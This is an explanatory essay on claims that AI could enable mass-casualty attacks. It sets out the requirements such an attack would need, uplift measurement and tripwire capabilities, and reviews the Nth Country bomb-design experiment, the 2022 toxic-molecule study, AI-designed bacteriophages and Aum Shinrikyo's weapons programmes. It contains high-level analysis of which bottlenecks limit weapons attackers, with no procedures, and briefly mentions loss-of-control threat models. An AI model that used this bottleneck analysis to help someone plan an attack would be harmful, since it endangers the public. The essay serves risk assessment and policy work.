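# What AI-enabled mass violence would require, and how claims of catastrophic risk can be tested

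## What a claim about AI-enabled mass violence has to specify

AI-enabled mass violence means the killing of very large numbers of people by someone who uses an artificial intelligence system to prepare or carry out an attack, or by such a system acting on its own. These systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write computer code and work through long tasks. Biologists also use more specialised models that predict and design proteins and genes. Since 2023, company executives, researchers and governments have warned that these tools could enable people to build weapons of mass destruction that they could never have built alone. Sceptics reply that the warnings go further than the evidence supports. The two sides often have different attackers, weapons and time frames in mind.

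The popular warning is that AI will let anyone make a weapon that kills millions. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a more careful version in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) brought the essay's passage on terrorism to a general readership. Amodei does not expect attacks as soon as they become possible. But adding up the chances across millions of people and a few years, he thinks it quite possible that somebody will carry out a large attack, and that the dead and injured could number "in the millions or more". In September 2026, AI researchers made a broader claim, publicly putting the chance that AI kills off humanity within a decade above zero. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divided the experts' worries into people turning very powerful AI into a weapon and people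 losing control of it.

Nobody can test the short form of the claim, because no result would count against it. If a laboratory study finds that novices with a chatbot fail at a basic procedure, a believer can answer that experts would have succeeded or that next year's model will do better. A sceptic can likewise dismiss a model's perfect score in a biology exam, because passing an exam is different from causing deaths. Both replies are fair until the claim specifies who would attack and by when, what harm would follow and on what scale, what the AI would contribute, and what the attacker could have done without it.

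"Anyone" covers a teenager, a postdoctoral virologist and the staff of a defence ministry, and AI may change the prospects of only one of them. Amodei is more precise at one point in the essay, where he says he thinks models are approaching the level at which, without safeguards, they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not in biology, through the whole process. The scale of the harm matters as much. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, according to Transformer's 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, which draws on interviews with biosecurity researchers. Proof that AI could help someone repeat an attack of that size would be alarming, but it would not be evidence that AI could help someone kill millions.

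A claim has to be equally specific about what the AI contributes. "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing," David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer. A chatbot that summarises textbooks does a different job from a design tool that only a trained biologist can operate. Amodei worries about a third job, advising an unskilled person for weeks or months and helping to fix each thing that goes wrong. The claim also needs a date, because without one it can never be proved wrong.

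A testable claim might be that before the end of 2028, a person with a science degree but no laboratory training will use a commercially available language model to cause an epidemic that kills at least a million people, and would have failed with the internet alone. The details are invented, but each could turn out to be wrong. The last part is hard to test directly because nobody can observe the same attacker trying again without AI, so researchers have to compare groups of people instead. Most serious warnings also concern probabilities, and a year without an attack does not refute a claim that the chance was ten per cent. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue for numerical forecasts in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* because a forecast that damage will rise "significantly" is hard to falsify, whereas a forecast of a tenfold rise gives people reason to review it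 if the yearly figures do not change.

### Seven requirements and the limiting step

Engineers in other dangerous industries write out the whole path from cause to harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies this practice to AI by requiring a well-formed scenario to specify the initial threat, the conditions that must already hold, the intermediate events in causal order, the barriers that may work or fail, and the final harm. For a mass-casualty event, meaning one with very many deaths, the conditions can be reduced to seven requirements.

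- Intent: someone wants to kill on that scale and goes on wanting it for as long as the preparation takes.
- Knowledge: the attacker knows, or can find out, what has to happen and in what order.
- Hands-on skill: the attacker can do the practical work, much of which depends on tacit knowledge, the kind that people learn by doing and struggle to put into writing.
- Materials and equipment: the attacker can obtain what the work needs.
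- Organisation: the people involved can divide the work, pay for it and keep it secret until they finish.
- Delivery: the weapon reaches a large number of people and harms them.
- Failure of defences: the AI company's safeguards, suppliers' checks, the police and the health services do not stop the attack or contain its effects.

AI can help with several of these but doesn't guarantee any of them. Meta acknowledges this in a passage of its safety policy, reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), that describes the path to catastrophe as often extremely complex, with many elements outside the model.

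The limiting step is the missing requirement that currently stops a given actor. Help with anything else changes little. Better instructions do not make a person with no wish to kill dangerous, and someone who has both the wish and the instructions still cannot carry out an attack without practical skill. According to Murray and colleagues, Rodriguez and co-authors quantified this idea for cyberattacks by defining a bottleneck as any step that takes at least a tenth of an attack's total resources, then estimating how much AI reduces the resources needed for that step.

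For a lone attacker, the limiting step depends on who the attacker is. Amodei argues that people with the ability to kill on a large scale may be less likely to have the motive. In his account, someone able to release a plague probably has long training, a promising career and a lot to lose, while the disturbed loner who wants to kill lacks the discipline to learn how. Transformer notes that American universities alone award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Trained biologists evidently lack the intent. Amodei fears that AI will give the ability to people who already have the motive. He also raises the best objection to this fear, that a project lasting months may demand more patience than most such people have, even with an AI to guide them. Sustained intent would then be the limiting step for the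 loner too, and better advice would not remove it. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection", since motives change and some terrorists have shown a great deal of patience.

A group can combine resources that no member has alone. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect lone actors to gain mainly information and troubleshooting help from AI, while organised groups can turn the same information into working capacity because they have the people and infrastructure. They treat insiders separately because authorised access gets an insider past the checks that stop outsiders. But Peter Bergen (2026), writing on al-Qaeda in the *CTC Sentinel*, cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars, as a reason to doubt that such groups can carry out a large-scale attack with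 weapons of mass destruction. If he is right, a rich group is limited more by skill, organisation or delivery than by money or people.

States with established weapons programmes already have most of the items on the list, and they hold back mainly because they have no reason to attack. Amodei remarks that even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks. A state with a second-rate programme, however, may lack top experts and find it risky to recruit them for secret work. In that case, an AI that could stand in for those experts would remove the limiting step.

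An AI system acting on its own would be strongest on knowledge, but for physical work, materials and delivery it would need people or machines that it does not have by default. Whether it could have anything like intent is disputed. The term "threat model" also fits this case badly. A threat model is a stated account of who causes the harm, by what route and with what capabilities, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) avoids the term because some AI risks have no clear attacker. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, the researcher Rohin Shah uses a version with two parts, an explanation of how a generally capable AI comes about and an explanation of how it then leads to catastrophe.

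### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much better an actor does with an AI system than without it. The baseline is usually what the same actor could do with the internet alone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects competing definitions of uplift. The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The British government's AI Safety Institute defines it in terms of bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has applied the word to the improvement of one model version over another, a comparison that doesn't involve people. Reports of "uplift" in two documents can therefore refer to different measurements. The word also implies improvement, although AI can make a novice do worse by misleading them.

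It has become hard to keep AI out of the internet-only baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines now have AI built in, so people in the comparison group may get AI help without asking for it. They can also use a chatbot at home. Either way, the measured uplift shrinks, even though AI as a whole contributes as much as before.

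The choice of baseline depends on the question. To find out whether AI in general has raised the danger, the relevant comparison is between today's attacker and one who has only search engines and textbooks. A decision about whether to release one more model calls for comparing it with the models people can already use. The second comparison will usually show a smaller increase in risk, but both are equally legitimate.

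### Relative and absolute increases

Uplift can be reported as a relative or an absolute increase, and the two sound very different. Suppose that 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds without AI and 2 in 1,000 succeed with it. AI then doubles the chance of success in relative terms and adds one success per 1,000 attempts in absolute terms. The table compares this case with that of an actor who starts from a much stronger position. All the numbers are invented.

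| Actor | Successes per 1,000 attempts without AI | With AI | Relative increase | Absolute increase per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individual | 1 | 2 | 100% | 1 |
| Skilled, well-equipped group | 200 | 240 | 20% | 40 |

The untrained individual's relative increase is five times the skilled group's, although the skilled group's absolute increase is forty times larger. Chan and colleagues make the same point about states. States may gain less in relative terms because they start from a higher baseline, but even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms once specialists and advanced laboratories use it.

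Amodei reports that, according to Anthropic's tests in mid-2025, language models might already be making people two or three times as likely to succeed in some of the areas that matter for such an attack. This estimate was enough for Anthropic to add safeguards, but he does not give the starting likelihood, so a reader cannot work out how much danger the model created. Tripling would raise a one-in-a-million chance to three in a million, and a one-in-five chance to three in five.

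A small absolute increase in the chance of success can still be harmful, depending on how many people try. One extra success per 1,000 attempts means one more attack in a century if ten people try each year, and ten more attacks every year if 10,000 try. Amodei's phrase about millions of people and a few years relies on this arithmetic. The argument is most open to challenge on how many people would try, which hardly anyone knows.

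### Marginal risk and tripwire capabilities

Two groups of questions help turn a vague warning into a specific claim. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) provides one group, written for a dispute over open models, whose developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that let anybody download and run the system. Its framework is meant to assess marginal risk, which is how much danger open models add to what closed models, or older tools such as web search, already create. The framework has six questions. What is the threat, who is the attacker and what resources does that attacker have? How much of this misuse already happens? What defences exist? What evidence shows that open models add to the risk, given that misuse and those defences? How easily could defenders adapt? What assumptions and uncertainties does the answer rest on?

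The paper applied the questions to two cases. It judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low at the time, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. It judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because open models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce and the models could not be recalled once released. The paper also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. It added that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but does not establish on its own that the risk has grown.

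The seven requirements describe what an attacker needs. Kapoor and colleagues add the conditions before the new model arrives and the defenders' response. In biology, they argue that language models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but that this information was already on the internet and access to it might not be a major barrier. Amodei answers that some key steps and much practical know-how were never available through a search engine. The two sides therefore disagree about which requirement is the limiting step, a question experiments can address.

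The paper acknowledges that its framework leaves out dangers nobody has thought of yet and offers no way to weigh a model's benefits against its risks. Any marginal comparison can also miss risk that accumulates. If each model is compared only with the one before it, ten releases in a row can each add little risk but together add a lot.

Holden Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024) defines a tripwire as an ability that, once a model has it, obliges the developer to have strong and possibly costly protections in place, or else to delay. Company safety policies contain similar lines, called capability thresholds. Karnofsky proposes five criteria for a good tripwire. First, it connects to a plausible threat model, so that wide release of a model with the ability would add to the risks society already faces. Second,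 the protections it calls for are difficult to put in place, since an easy fix needs no commitment years ahead. Third, the potential damage without those protections is very high; he looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in total damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. Fourth, the ability is described exactly enough to guide the design of a demanding test. Fifth, models might have the ability fairly soon.

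Karnofsky's first candidate tripwire shows how much a usable claim has to contain. It describes a person with a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, but no deep expertise. With AI advice as good as a human expert's, this person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. For a moderately resourced state, the bar is weapons development at least as good as a well-resourced team of top experts could have managed as of 2023. Fixing the year keeps the baseline from rising with each new AI release. Karnofsky adds a scale, a deadline and a link to action, while Kapoor and colleagues ask more searching questions about defences. Karnofsky presents his damage estimates as plausible guesses and says that further analysis might remove some tripwires from his list.

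### Kinds of evidence, ranked by how directly they bear on harm

Karnofsky also describes the experiment that would come closest to an answer. Researchers would give determined, reasonably talented people time, money, basic equipment and an AI model, instruct them to produce and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had everything except the model. Nobody can run this experiment. Even in milder versions, researchers who study AI help with weapons, or publish the results, may inadvertently violate national security laws or treaties, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Researchers instead use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and governments often classify the relevant data. The existing evidence falls into five kinds, from least to most direct: model scores, written plans, hands-on trials, recorded misuse and actual harm.

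Benchmarks score models on fixed sets of questions or tasks. They test only knowledge, and no human attacker takes part. Transformer reports that leading models were already close to perfect on some common multiple-choice biology tests in 2023, but textbook learning doesn't teach a newcomer to handle laboratory equipment. Karnofsky points out that easy tests are informative mainly when a model fails them, because failure shows that the model is far from the dangerous ability. Models now pass these tests, so the results offer little reassurance, and no equally clear evidence has replaced them.

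In studies of written plans, volunteers with and without AI work out how they would proceed, and specialists grade the results. Such a study has an actor and a baseline, and it tests knowledge and, in part, organisation. However, specialists can approve a plan that would fail at the first practical difficulty.

In hands-on trials, people are randomly assigned to do physical work on a harmless stand-in with or without AI. These trials test practical skill, for which Chan and colleagues find the case for uplift weaker than for work done on a computer. Researchers disagree about what the trials are for. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for a significance threshold of 0.005 for any new causal claim, where many fields accept 0.05. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tried out a protocol on volunteers and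 concluded that pursuing statistical power makes no sense here, and that researchers should describe how AI changes what people do. Such descriptions can identify the step at which novices fail, but only a large enough comparison can show whether AI gets more of them past it. Neither design tests intent, because the volunteers don't intend to cause harm.

Records of misuse include people who intend harm, and someone asking for help with an attack is closer to causing harm than a study volunteer is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists usage data and incident reports, along with capability tests and uplift studies, among the evidence that a risk model has to combine. Misuse records are weaker evidence about cause, however, because they have no control group and, if the company intervenes, it is unclear how far the person would have got. They are also incomplete, since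 developers of open models do not, by default, see how people use copies on their own machines.

Actual harm is the most direct evidence because it shows that every requirement was met, though someone still has to establish what the AI contributed. There are a great many cyberattacks to examine, but Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. She doubts that anyone can tell from so few whether knowledge was the barrier. Murray and colleagues argue that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on the risk. That bound applies to the attackers and AI models of those years, and it loosens as models become more capable.

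## Designs on paper: the 1964 bomb experiment and the 2022 list of toxic molecules

People who believe that AI will make weapons of mass destruction easy to obtain often cite two results. In the 1960s, young physicists at an American government laboratory designed a nuclear bomb from public sources. In 2022, researchers at a drug company reported that their software had listed tens of thousands of molecules as probably toxic. The physicists did not build the bomb and the researchers did not make any of the molecules, so both results are evidence mainly about knowledge, one of the seven requirements.

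### The Nth Country Experiment

The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designs American nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment in the spring of 1964. Four countries had the bomb, and officials wanted to know how many more could get it. The year before, President Kennedy had warned that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that has published the surviving documents. The laboratory asked whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could design a bomb using only unclassified technology (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Nth Country Experiment*, 2019).

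David Dobson and David Pipkorn had recently finished their doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory had expected the job to take a year, but Dobson and Selden handed in their final draft in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. They could use published literature and the laboratory's computers, but no secret information. Their supervisors communicated with them only in writing, because the physicists might have learned from a facial expression that they were on the right track. Few modern studies of AI control so strictly what help their volunteers receive.

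In April 1967 the laboratory put the design through a "hypothetical test". The result is still partly secret because the Department of Energy removed the conclusions from the report before releasing it. Stober (2003), in *No Experience Necessary*, took the experiment to show that three postdocs with no nuclear knowledge "could design a working atom bomb". Dobson later recalled that after their last briefing James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, told the two of them that the bomb, if built, would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

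Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, objected in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012) that this was a vague remark, remembered decades later. He reviewed the surviving parts of a critique by two of the laboratory's scientists, whose calculations disagreed with the physicists' predictions and who saw no good reason for confidence in the predicted size of the explosion. Wellerstein found nothing in the report to suggest that anyone except the physicists expected the design to work as planned. His hunch was that it would have produced a much smaller explosion than Hiroshima's, if any.

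Documents released since then count somewhat against him. Introducing a secret briefing, Frank said the only unclassified facts about the experiment were that the physicists had used public sources and that it had succeeded. In a notice, the State Department likewise credited them with a "workable nuclear weapons design". Neither document gives the grounds for this judgement, and "success" might only mean that the physicists had produced a design worth taking seriously. The bomb would most likely have exploded with a force its designers could not reliably predict, but the calculations that could settle the matter are still classified.

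Stober's title is misleading about the three physicists involved. They had no experience with weapons, but when an official asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested that they could not. The laboratory selected its postdocs strictly, and these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The experiment therefore did not test what people without training in physics could do.

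In a 2003 headline, *The Guardian* wrongly reported that two students had "built" a bomb. The two were not students, and they produced only a design on paper. The experiment assumed that the imaginary country had the laboratories, factories and several hundred workers that production would need. According to the report, the main expense would be producing the nuclear material, and the National Security Archive still considers access to such material the biggest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Frank told officials that a stolen set of blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find it much harder to pass on knowledge and understanding.

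History gives some support to this view. By 1980 fewer than ten countries had nuclear weapons, although three capable physicists had apparently designed one more than a decade earlier. Something other than design, which may have been the difficulty of getting the material, was holding most governments back. But treaties and alliances also gave many of them reasons not to want a bomb, so the small number of nuclear powers does not establish which requirement was the hardest to meet.

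By 1967, a government able to hire three good physicists for a few years could apparently get a bomb design without AI, so AI would have less to add to that part of the work. A group without such people would gain more from an AI that could replace them, but would still need everything the experiment assumed. When asked about terrorists after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Selden thought a bomb was "certainly possible" for a group that was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. Wellerstein thinks the experiment is no guide to that question, because the laboratory had asked for a weapon that would matter militarily to a state.

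### The 2022 list of toxic molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, uses AI to look for new medicines. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company to talk about how such software might be misused. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company, with two arms control specialists, reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022 that they had reversed the aim of a program that normally steers away from toxic molecules. In under six hours, the program listed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be toxic, some of them known chemical weapons and many of them new. It rated many of the new ones as more toxic than one of the deadliest known nerve agents.

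All of those ratings were computer predictions. "We did not synthesize any molecules and we did not test anything," Ekins wrote in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, a reply to the questions that followed. The team also had not worked out whether the new molecules could be made. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line just by running the program, and decided to go no further. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe told the magazine that they were right to stop once they had shown a potential threat. The figure of 40,000 measures how fast the program produces candidates. Because the team stopped there, nobody knows how many of those candidates would actually be toxic, stable or possible to make.

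This distinction soon got lost. In August 2022, Patja, Sewell and colleagues introduced a podcast with two of the study's authors, *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*, by saying that the model could design "thousands of new biochemical weapons in a matter of hours". A molecule becomes a weapon only after someone has made enough of it and found a way to expose people to it.

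The authors had a narrower purpose. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes their hope that the paper would be "a wake-up call" for companies that use AI to discover drugs. They wanted scientific conferences to discuss misuse, universities to teach ethics to more of their students, and companies to control who could use their models. They worried about "an adversarial state or other actor looking for a technological edge", which would presumably already have chemists.

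Chris von Csefalvay, who knows this kind of modelling well, agreed that the tools could be misused but disagreed with almost every conclusion drawn from that. In *A different shade of grey* (2022), he calls the paper an example of "trivial genius", because anyone in the field knows that a program built to avoid toxicity can also seek it. Predicted toxicity is only one of the properties that a weapon's designers care about, and he argues that no model could reliably tell whether a molecule was practical and affordable to make. His most damaging objection is that nobody needs a new molecule, because states willing to break the ban on chemical weapons already have old ones that work. He adds that well-funded groups could have used such software for years, and that it has not yielded much.

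Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* argues that if a list of promising molecules were enough, AI would already have produced miracle drugs. Drug companies have money, staff and legal permission, yet most of their candidates still fail somewhere between computer design and use in patients. Anyone trying to turn a list into a weapon would face many of the same difficulties. The comparison is limited because a medicine, unlike a poison, has to be safe as well as effective.

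Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that they have shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. She thought it was too early to regulate the software, since no one had shown that it could readily help to develop a weapon. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied that producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the work. Both can be right, because a faster first step helps someone who can carry out the later ones.

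In response to the complaint that he had not made any of the molecules, Ekins pointed out that the program had rediscovered known weapons, which he considered enough validation. This is reasonable evidence that the predictions were not random, but it provides little evidence about the thousands of new molecules. He also noted that drug companies are under pressure to make and test what their AI proposes, and that some might lack the ethical check that had stopped his own company. People had emailed him to ask for the molecules, and he refused. Their motives are unknown.

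### AI-designed viruses that worked

Three years later, researchers built virus genomes that an AI had designed. *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, a preprint of September 2025, reported the first complete, working bacteriophage genomes designed by AI. Bacteriophages are viruses that infect bacteria and not people, animals or plants. *Science* published the study in August 2026. According to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026), the team, led by Brian Hie of Stanford University and the Arc Institute, narrowed thousands of candidates down to nearly 300 designs and built 285 of them. Sixteen produced viruses that reproduced and killed bacteria, and some of these outcompeted a natural virus.

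About one in eighteen of the designs that the team built worked, even after a good deal of filtering. The 2022 list had no comparable figure. The number of working objects depends on how many designs someone can build as well as on how good the designs are. A success rate of 6 per cent is useful to a laboratory that can build hundreds of designs, but not to a person who cannot build any.

The study therefore shows that AI designs in biology are not only theoretical. It doesn't show that an amateur could repeat the work, because trained scientists with a well-equipped laboratory chose, built and tested the designs. It also doesn't show that the method would succeed with viruses that infect people. The intended use was medical, and the technique could lead to treatments for infections that resist antibiotics, according to Kovac, in *AI just created a virus not found in nature* (2026), though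 some scientists fear misuse. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, writing alongside the study in *Science*, wanted the law to require companies that make genetic material to check orders for dangerous sequences, which is now voluntary. These checks would take place at the point where a design on a computer becomes a physical object. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* (2026) adds controls on the AI models beforehand and surveillance for outbreaks afterwards.

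### From "AI can design it" to "someone can do it"

Set against the seven requirements, the three cases leave most of the path to a mass-casualty event untouched.

| Requirement | Nth Country Experiment | 2022 molecule list | AI-designed bacterial viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | An assignment from the laboratory | None | None |
| Knowledge | A design that probably worked | Untested predictions | 16 working designs out of 285 built |
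| Hands-on skill | Outside the study | Outside the study | Already present in the team |
| Materials and equipment | An assumption | Outside the study | Already present in the laboratory |
| Organisation | An assumption | Outside the study | An ordinary research team |
| Delivery | On paper only | Outside the study | Outside the study |
| Failure of defences | Outside the study | Outside the study | Outside the study |

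The requirements left blank in the table have to be tested separately, because a blank does not prove that a requirement is hard to meet. A later trial with 153 novices tested hands-on skill, and the history of Aum Shinrikyo is better evidence on organisation.

Someone worried about AI could accept all this and reply that some actors already have everything except the design. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI raises an actor's chance of getting a working design from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10. For a lone novice with a 1 in 10,000 chance of managing the rest, the overall chance rises from 1 in 100,000 to 9 in 100,000. For a state laboratory with an even chance of managing the rest, it rises from 5 per cent to 45 per cent. A study that is almost irrelevant to the novice could therefore matter a great deal for the laboratory.

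The reply is logically sound, but it matters only if such actors exist. For chemical weapons, von Csefalvay's objection is hard to answer, because a state with the chemists and the factories can use an old design. The nuclear case is similar if the 1967 design was as good as Frank said. The reply is strongest for biology. An expert team might want something that does not exist in nature and no human could readily design, and the work on bacterial viruses makes this more plausible than it was in 2022. Even so, the team would have to want a weapon that could spread back to its own side.

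### Agents that operate biological tools

RAND notes that biological design software generally takes specialised expertise to run, and this has been a barrier to misuse by non-experts. AI agents, which are language models that can plan a long task and operate other software by themselves, may lower this barrier.

*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief published by the Frontier Model Forum on July 31, 2026, deals with this combination. The Forum is an industry body whose members include the leading American AI companies. The brief distinguishes two dangers that public debate tends to conflate. Agents could lower barriers to entry by choosing and running tools for people with little training and explaining the results. They could also raise the ceiling of harm by helping experts design something worse than they could before. Lowering the barriers requires no advance in biology,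 since the agent only has to give untrained people abilities that specialists already have.

The first danger, which concerns novices, is easy to overstate. An agent that runs design software for a beginner supplies knowledge and perhaps some of the planning, but the beginner still has only a design file. The Forum concedes something close to this when it writes that agents could reduce the practical burden of an attack even if they do not fundamentally change "the underlying scientific challenge". The second danger restates the limiting-step reply, with a sophisticated group as the actor who lacks a design.

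Automated laboratories could narrow the remaining gap. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a report by expert advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the international ban. It finds that AI tools could cut the time and expertise needed to design toxic chemicals, and that laboratories run by software and accessed remotely may reduce the dependence on tacit knowledge. If that happened widely, a design would be more useful to people who cannot do practical work, and Frank's point about blueprints would be somewhat weaker. For now such laboratories are found mostly in advanced research settings, and the advisers recommend monitoring their spread. The laboratories' owners can also check what customers request.

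It is less clear what agents can already do. The Forum cites a RAND assessment from June 2026 in which agents could handle the first steps of choosing and operating several biological tools. Most of the Forum's other warnings come from conversations with experts and use the word "may", which is reasonable for a document that calls its findings preliminary. The Forum wants developers to test agents and tools together because separate tests could miss what the combination can do. Such a test would still end with a design unless someone also measured what people could build from it.

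## Aum Shinrikyo and what money, scientists and secrecy achieved

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made weapons and used them, whereas the physicists at Livermore and the chemists in North Carolina stopped at the design stage. Because the cult did this decades before a chatbot could have helped, its record is the best available baseline for what a rich and determined private group can do without AI.

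Aum began as a yoga school. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to teach that only his strict followers would survive a coming Armageddon. On March 20, 1995, members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway at rush hour, killing 13 people and injuring thousands, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. Later counts put the deaths at 14. Aum had also used the gas in Matsumoto in 1994, and Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) gives a total of 20 deaths for the two attacks. Aum also had a biological programme, which killed nobody.

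An epidemic that killed a million people would be 50,000 times as deadly as both attacks together. Transformer estimates that the subway attack could have killed hundreds of people, potentially thousands, if the cult had carried out its original plan. Even that toll would have been far below the millions of deaths in Amodei's warning.

### A billion dollars and a dozen insiders

Staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations visited Japan five months after the subway attack. According to the subcommittee's *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), most of the officials and experts they met put Aum's worldwide membership at 40,000 to 60,000, with more followers in Russia than in Japan. The Japanese government estimated the cult's assets at over 100 billion yen, then about $1 billion. Members handed over their savings and homes. Aum also sold Asahara's bathwater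 at $20 a bottle and ran computer shops and noodle restaurants.

The Senate staff found that Aum also had scientists, including graduates of leading universities with degrees in medicine, biochemistry and genetic engineering. Aum copied the structure of the Japanese government, and the cult's own Ministry of Science and Technology reportedly had more than 300 members. Aum's chief chemist reportedly joined because the cult had better research facilities than his university. Aum also had followers in the police and the armed forces, some of whom passed it secret information.

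Most of Aum's members were believers who knew nothing about the weapons, so its membership figures exaggerate the workforce behind the attacks. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, of whom roughly a dozen insiders carried out its crimes, according to Philipp Bleek's *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, a brief for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The weapons work lasted from 1990 to 1995, and a very small group was responsible for it for most of that time.

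### Secrecy, rank and haste

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led a study of Aum Shinrikyo for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The study, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), examined how the cult worked, drawing on interviews and correspondence with its former leaders, and a second edition (2012) added more from insiders. Many of those leaders were on death row and may have had reasons to slant their accounts. The head of the biological programme did not talk to the team, so the study is less reliable on that programme than on the chemical one.

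The study found that money, information and materials rarely held Aum back. The cult was short of suitable people, and secrecy made the shortage worse. Aum couldn't advertise for specialists as a drug company could, so its leaders gave each job to whichever trusted believer seemed to fit. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had trained in a different branch of biology from the one his job mainly required. In late 1994 the cult tried and failed to recruit experienced weapons engineers from Russia.

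The leaders did nearly all the important work themselves, even driving the trucks. This kept the programme secret but limited it to the skills of a handful of people. When something went wrong, they could not ask an outside expert why.

Asahara's absolute authority made programmes easy to start and fund. However, Danzig and colleagues found that people rose in the cult through devotion and fundraising more than through skill. The Senate staff recorded that Asahara's 11-year-old daughter headed his secretariat. Senior members competed for his favour and often exaggerated the progress of their projects, so he based his decisions on reports written to please him. His rushed orders also led to accidents and failures.

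Fear of the police delayed Aum's weapons programme for years, then prompted the attack that made the cult famous. The study calls the Japanese police's pursuit of Aum "remarkably lax". Occasional police action still frightened the leaders into shelving the weapons work several times, though they never gave up the aim. In March 1995, members of the armed forces warned the cult that the police were planning a raid. Asahara knew of the plan by March 18 and ordered an attack, which his followers carried out two days later. Danzig and colleagues consider that attack premature and less destructive than it might have been.

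Organisation and secrecy are hard to combine because each specialist who joins a plot is one more person who may talk. Aum chose secrecy, which made it less competent. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) puts more of the blame on the cult's fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership than on secrecy. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) suggests that cults may be among the groups least suited to such work because a paranoid atmosphere is bad for scientific judgement, which would mean that the beliefs that made Aum's leaders want to kill on a huge scale also made them less able to do so.

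### Why state programmes struggled too

Bad organisation cannot be the whole explanation, because the chemical and biological programmes had the same leader, money and need for secrecy, but only the chemical one killed anybody. Danzig attributed the difference to the kind of skill each required. He said when the study came out that a suitably trained chemist can get a long way with written instructions, whereas biological work needs "a hands-on feel". On this view, tacit knowledge was the limiting step for the biological programme. One cult with a badly matched head of biology is weak evidence for a general rule, but the history of state programmes also supports it.

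Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who doubted that a list of toxic molecules amounted to a weapon, has studied that history in most detail. Her article *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) disputes the common belief that knowledge of biological weapons passes easily from one group to another. She argues that past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, show that having the right information and experts does not guarantee success. Her 2014 book of the same name draws on interviews with scientists from both countries. She argues that the work depends on specialised knowledge, which scientists largely learn from one another, because living organisms behave unpredictably. A team whose members do not share what they know will keep repeating mistakes, however good each of them is.

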